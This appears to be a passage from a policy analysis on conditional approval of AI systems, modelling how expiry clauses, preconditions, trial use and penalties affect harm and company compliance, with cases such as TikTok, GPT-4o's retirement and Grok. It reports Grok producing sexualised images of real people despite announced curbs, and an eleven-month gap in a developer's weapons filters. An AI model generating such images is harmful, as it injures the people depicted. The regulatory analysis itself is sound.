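The precondition has the lowest harm in the table, but it also provides the least service, so the policies can't be compared on harm alone. Under each of the last four policies, the public can expect 13.2 months of service with the safeguard. These policies differ only in how many months of service they add without it: 10.8 under open-ended approval, 7.65 if officials waive the expiry half the time, 4.5 if they always enforce it, and none under a precondition.

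The choice therefore depends on whether a month of service without the safeguard does more good than harm. Suppose the harm is 10 units a month. If the service is worth 12 units a month to the public before subtracting that harm, an unmitigated month yields a net gain of 2, and the regulator should approve the system at once, even without a promised safeguard. If the service is worth only 6, an unmitigated month yields a net loss of 4, and the regulator should wait for the safeguard.

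The expiry clause is never the best policy in this version of the model, because it allows some unmitigated months and forbids others even though all are worth the same. Uncertainty about the value of the service doesn't change this, since only the average value matters unless the regulator expects to learn more. A cautious official might still like the clause because it avoids the worst outcome of either extreme.

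Taking the promise at face value can also lead a regulator to approve a system that does more harm than good. On the company's account, open-ended approval is justified if a month of service is worth more than 3 units (72 divided by 24), but with the real odds, a month has to be worth more than 5.6 units.

### When approval changes whether the safeguard arrives

So far we have assumed that the policy doesn't affect when the safeguard arrives. But a company that will lose its approval at month 6 if the safeguard isn't ready may work faster. Suppose this threat raises the chance of an on-time safeguard from 50 to 80 percent, with a 15 percent chance that it arrives in month 15 and a 5 percent chance that it never arrives. The table gives the total value of the service minus the harm.

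| Policy and odds | A month of service is worth 6 | A month of service is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended approval, original odds | 9.6 | 153.6 |
| Enforced expiry, original odds | 34.8 | 141.0 |
| Precondition, original odds | 52.8 | 132.0 |
| Enforced expiry, better odds | 58.2 | 188.7 |
| Precondition, better odds | 72.6 | 181.5 |

If a month is worth 12, the expiry clause is now the best option. The public benefits from the early months, and the company has a reason to finish the safeguard. A condition with a deadline is most useful in cases like this, where the product deserves approval anyway but the company would delay the safeguard if nobody could withdraw the approval.

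If a month is worth only 6, faster work by the company doesn't justify early approval, because a precondition gives the company at least as much reason to hurry. Early approval has to provide something that refusal can't, such as sales revenue to pay for the safeguard. If the company needed that revenue, a precondition could reduce the chance of ever getting the safeguard. In the model, the enforced expiry with its original odds does better than the precondition if refusal cuts the chance of an on-time safeguard from 50 percent to below about 29 percent and the safeguards lost this way never arrive.

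Regulators should ask for evidence before accepting that a company needs revenue from a product to pay for a promised mitigation. Small antibiotic makers did complete far fewer required studies than large ones, but they were still short of money after approval. The largest AI developers can hardly argue that they need revenue from an unsafe model to pay for a filter. A start-up might have a better case, though an investor or a grant could also pay for the work.

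### When use reveals the harm

A regulator may also approve a product early to find out how dangerous it is. Suppose unmitigated harm is equally likely to be 4 or 16 units a month, and a month of service is worth 8. The average harm is still 10, more than the service is worth, so a regulator that learns nothing should wait for the safeguard. Waiting gives an expected net value of 79.2 at the original odds.

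Suppose one month of use reveals the true harm. If harm is 4, the regulator lets the system continue, and the total net value is 122.4. If harm is 16, the regulator suspends the system until the safeguard works, and the total is 71.2 after a loss of 8 in the first month. The average of the two totals is 96.8, so the trial month is worthwhile even though it loses 2 units on average.

The trial month only works if the regulator would suspend the system after bad results. If the regulator lets a system with 16 units of harm keep running, the total falls to minus 7.2. The trial month is better than waiting only if officials would act on bad results more than 55 percent of the time.

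*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) gives a more general version of this result. In its model, the regulator learns about a product's effects only after it is in use. If the company would go ahead either way, the regulator should block the product in advance only when its expected effect is harmful and undoing the approval later would cost too much. A trial becomes more attractive when the range of possible effects is wider or more time remains to use what the regulator learns.

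The economist Joshua Gans applies similar reasoning to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, society adopts AI over two periods and learns about any damage by using it. Suppose the benefit is 1 per period, the damage is 3 if AI proves harmful, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the chance of damage is at most 33 percent. If full adoption reveals the damage and society can reverse it, Gans's payoff formula raises the limit to about 49 percent. (The manuscript prints a higher threshold because it has a minus sign where the formula implies a plus.) If society can't reverse adoption, full adoption at the start is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is at most about 21 percent.

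*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) is more cautious and recommends gradual adoption while society learns about the risks. Gans attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about how that learning happens. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns over time whether or not anyone adopts the technology, so waiting is informative. Which model fits depends on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, but they would struggle to measure there how years of chatbot use affect schoolchildren.

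Restricted use can also be informative, so learning about a product doesn't require leaving the public unprotected. A placebo-controlled trial revealed a small excess of cancers among people taking lorcaserin, which ordinary sales probably would not have shown. In the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, a physician still checked every renewal, and the state learned how often physicians disagreed with the AI.

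*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends a similar approach when the risk is uncertain and large. The regulator first limits the system to a small group of users, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. The paper cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of a company limiting a release by its own choice. In the paper's model, if a release can't be reversed, the regulator should allow only systems that already look worth having.

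*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) shows that a company may have no reason to investigate whether its product is harmful if the regulator will allow the product while the harm is unknown but can fine the company once the harm is proved. A regulator that approves a product in order to learn should therefore specify what the company must measure and give someone else access to the data. This condition may be worth more than a promised safeguard, because the regulator needs the data to decide whether to keep allowing the product.

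### What makes a company comply

The odds in the model partly reflect what the company stands to gain by ignoring its promise. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a person breaks a rule if the expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, applies the idea to all kinds of violations, including white-collar crime. For a company that cares only about money, this becomes a simple condition: it complies if

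cost of compliance < probability of detection and punishment × penalty.

If a safeguard costs $5 million and there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator notices its absence and acts, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make compliance cheaper. New York's RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, so a single fine would be too small even if it were certain.

Losing the approval can be a much larger penalty. If the system earns $4 million a month in profit, losing it for the last 18 months costs $72 million. A 10 percent chance of that is an expected loss of $7.2 million, more than the safeguard costs. If the company believes officials would back down half the time, the expected loss drops to $3.6 million, and it saves money by breaking its promise.

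An expiry clause improves these odds for the regulator because the approval ends unless the company proves that the safeguard works, so nobody has to discover a breach. Even if officials waive the expiry half the time, the company's expected loss is $36 million. So even an unreliable clause can be a strong incentive, provided the company can't predict that it will get the waiver. The 102.9 units of harm in the first table may then be too high, because that calculation leaves the safeguard's odds unchanged.

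Regulators can also reduce the cost that remains after approval by having companies start the work beforehand. If a confirmatory trial is underway at approval, for example, the company has already paid for part of it. A safeguard that slows the service or turns away paying customers is different because it keeps costing the company money, which gives the company a continuing reason to remove it.

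In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment deters a company that weighs only expected costs as much as doubling the penalty does. But Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly think the chance of punishment matters more than the size of the penalty. If they are right, money for inspectors would deter more violations than a higher maximum fine. The chance of punishment also depends on the regulator's willingness to act on the violations it detects. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had already found many of its faults, so more inspections would have added little pressure on the bank.

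The formula leaves out other reasons companies comply, such as their staff thinking it right, the risk that customers would object, and the fear of lawsuits. But lawsuits may only weakly deter the worst harms. Guerreiro and colleagues note that limited liability protects developers from paying the full cost of very large damages, which strengthens the case for acting before release.

### Why withdrawal becomes less credible

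A threat to withdraw a product deters a company only if it expects the regulator to carry it out. In the first version of the model, where a month of service is worth 6 units, suppose the safeguard has not arrived by month 6. There is now a 60 percent chance that it will arrive at month 15 and a 40 percent chance that it never will. If the system stays on, the public can expect another 12.6 months without the safeguard, each with a net loss of 4 units, for a total loss of 50.4 units. Suspending the system is worthwhile if the loss from disruption to users is smaller than this total.

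If officials wait until month 10, the loss they can still prevent falls to 34.4, because fewer of the 24 months remain. By then, more people have probably reorganised their work around the system, so withdrawing it would be more disruptive. Officials can therefore be right to back down later even if they were right to threaten withdrawal at the start, and the company can predict this.

The threat of suspension is even weaker when a product is worth having without its safeguard, because the public loses something every month the product is suspended. The regulator's only reason to carry out the threat may be to show the next company that it will enforce its conditions, which is hard to explain to current users.

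Companies can deliberately make an approval harder to withdraw. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a company able to influence the cost of undoing an approval will raise it above the level that is best for society. They cite Facebook, which began integrating WhatsApp with its own platform after regulators had approved the purchase, making a breakup more expensive. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, describe companies that grow "too big to ban" and mobilise their users for political support.

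The TikTok case shows that a deadline can go unenforced under this kind of pressure. In April 2024 Congress gave the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell it or face a US ban, with the option of one 90-day extension, according to *A TikTok Ban Timeline* (Bernard, 2025). The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. The app went dark for about 14 hours and returned after President-elect Donald Trump promised that its service providers would face no penalties. Trump then repeatedly delayed enforcement until a new joint venture took over key parts of the US business in January 2026.

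The deadline still had some effect, since ByteDance gave up part of its control, though a year late. TikTok is also an unusual case, with an enormous audience and a dispute that became part of trade talks with China. But the president waived the deadline even though it had almost everything a regulator could want from an expiry clause, including a fixed date, an act of Congress and a Supreme Court ruling.

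Even a company that wants to withdraw its own product can have trouble doing so. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but reversed the decision within 24 hours after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement from ChatGPT once only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

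Regulators can keep the threat of withdrawing approval credible by verifying the safeguard before they let many people use the product. They can also use penalties that do the public little harm, such as suspending a wetland bank's credit sales. Both are easier to arrange before approval than after people rely on the product.

### Where AI differs from drugs and wetlands

An AI model can be out of date before a mitigation promised for a later date is due. GPT-5 launched in August 2025 and left ChatGPT in February 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Its successor, GPT-5.1, left ChatGPT on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but remained available to software developers.

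If the modelled system lasted six months instead of 24, a safeguard due at month 15 would be worthless. Expected harm would be 48 units, only a fifth less than the 60 expected with no promise. If the company kept its promise, the figure would be 36. An expiry at month 6 would never take effect. A regulator can avoid this by attaching the condition to the service, so that it carries over to each new model. Rapid replacement also helps because users who can move to a safer successor have less reason to resist the withdrawal of the old model, and every new release is another chance to check.

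Checking once before release is not enough for a safeguard that someone can switch off. A developer would struggle to remove a wetland overnight, but AI safeguards can stop working without any visible change, as with the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons filters. In the model, if the safeguard is off for a quarter of the months when it should be running, average harm across those months rises from 2 units to 4, and expected harm under the precondition doubles from 26.4 to 52.8.

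Some of these checks take unusually little effort. In January 2026 the social media company X announced new curbs on sexualised images made by Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Nine Reuters reporters in the US and Britain then tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and one another, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, in many of which the reporters said that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. In a second round later that month, it did so for 29 of 43 prompts. Rival chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same or nearly identical requests, which suggests that a working safeguard was feasible.

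The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but a drop of that size could be due to chance, and the companies did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed. Remote testing can show that a public safeguard fails without showing why. It also helps little with safeguards inside a company, such as monitoring its own AI agents or protecting a model from theft. To check those, a regulator needs access to the company's systems.

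Governments can also cut off an online service quickly. Malaysia and Indonesia moved to ban Grok in January 2026 over sexually explicit deepfakes (Ang, 2026, *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI*). Cutting off the service isn't enough if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. Since such a release can't be undone, the regulator has to be satisfied with the promised mitigations beforehand.

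Indonesia let Grok return within weeks, conditionally and under strict supervision. Republic World's *Indonesia Lets Elon Musk’s Grok Back Online Under Tight Supervision* (2026) reports that X had committed in writing to improve the service and obey the law. The announcement came on 1 February, four days after the second Reuters test ended. The Reuters reporters weren't in Indonesia, so Grok may have behaved differently there. The ministry had suspended Grok for lacking a working safeguard, and it may have checked Grok privately before letting it return. But if the ministry had only the written commitment, it accepted a promise of a safeguard without evidence that one worked.
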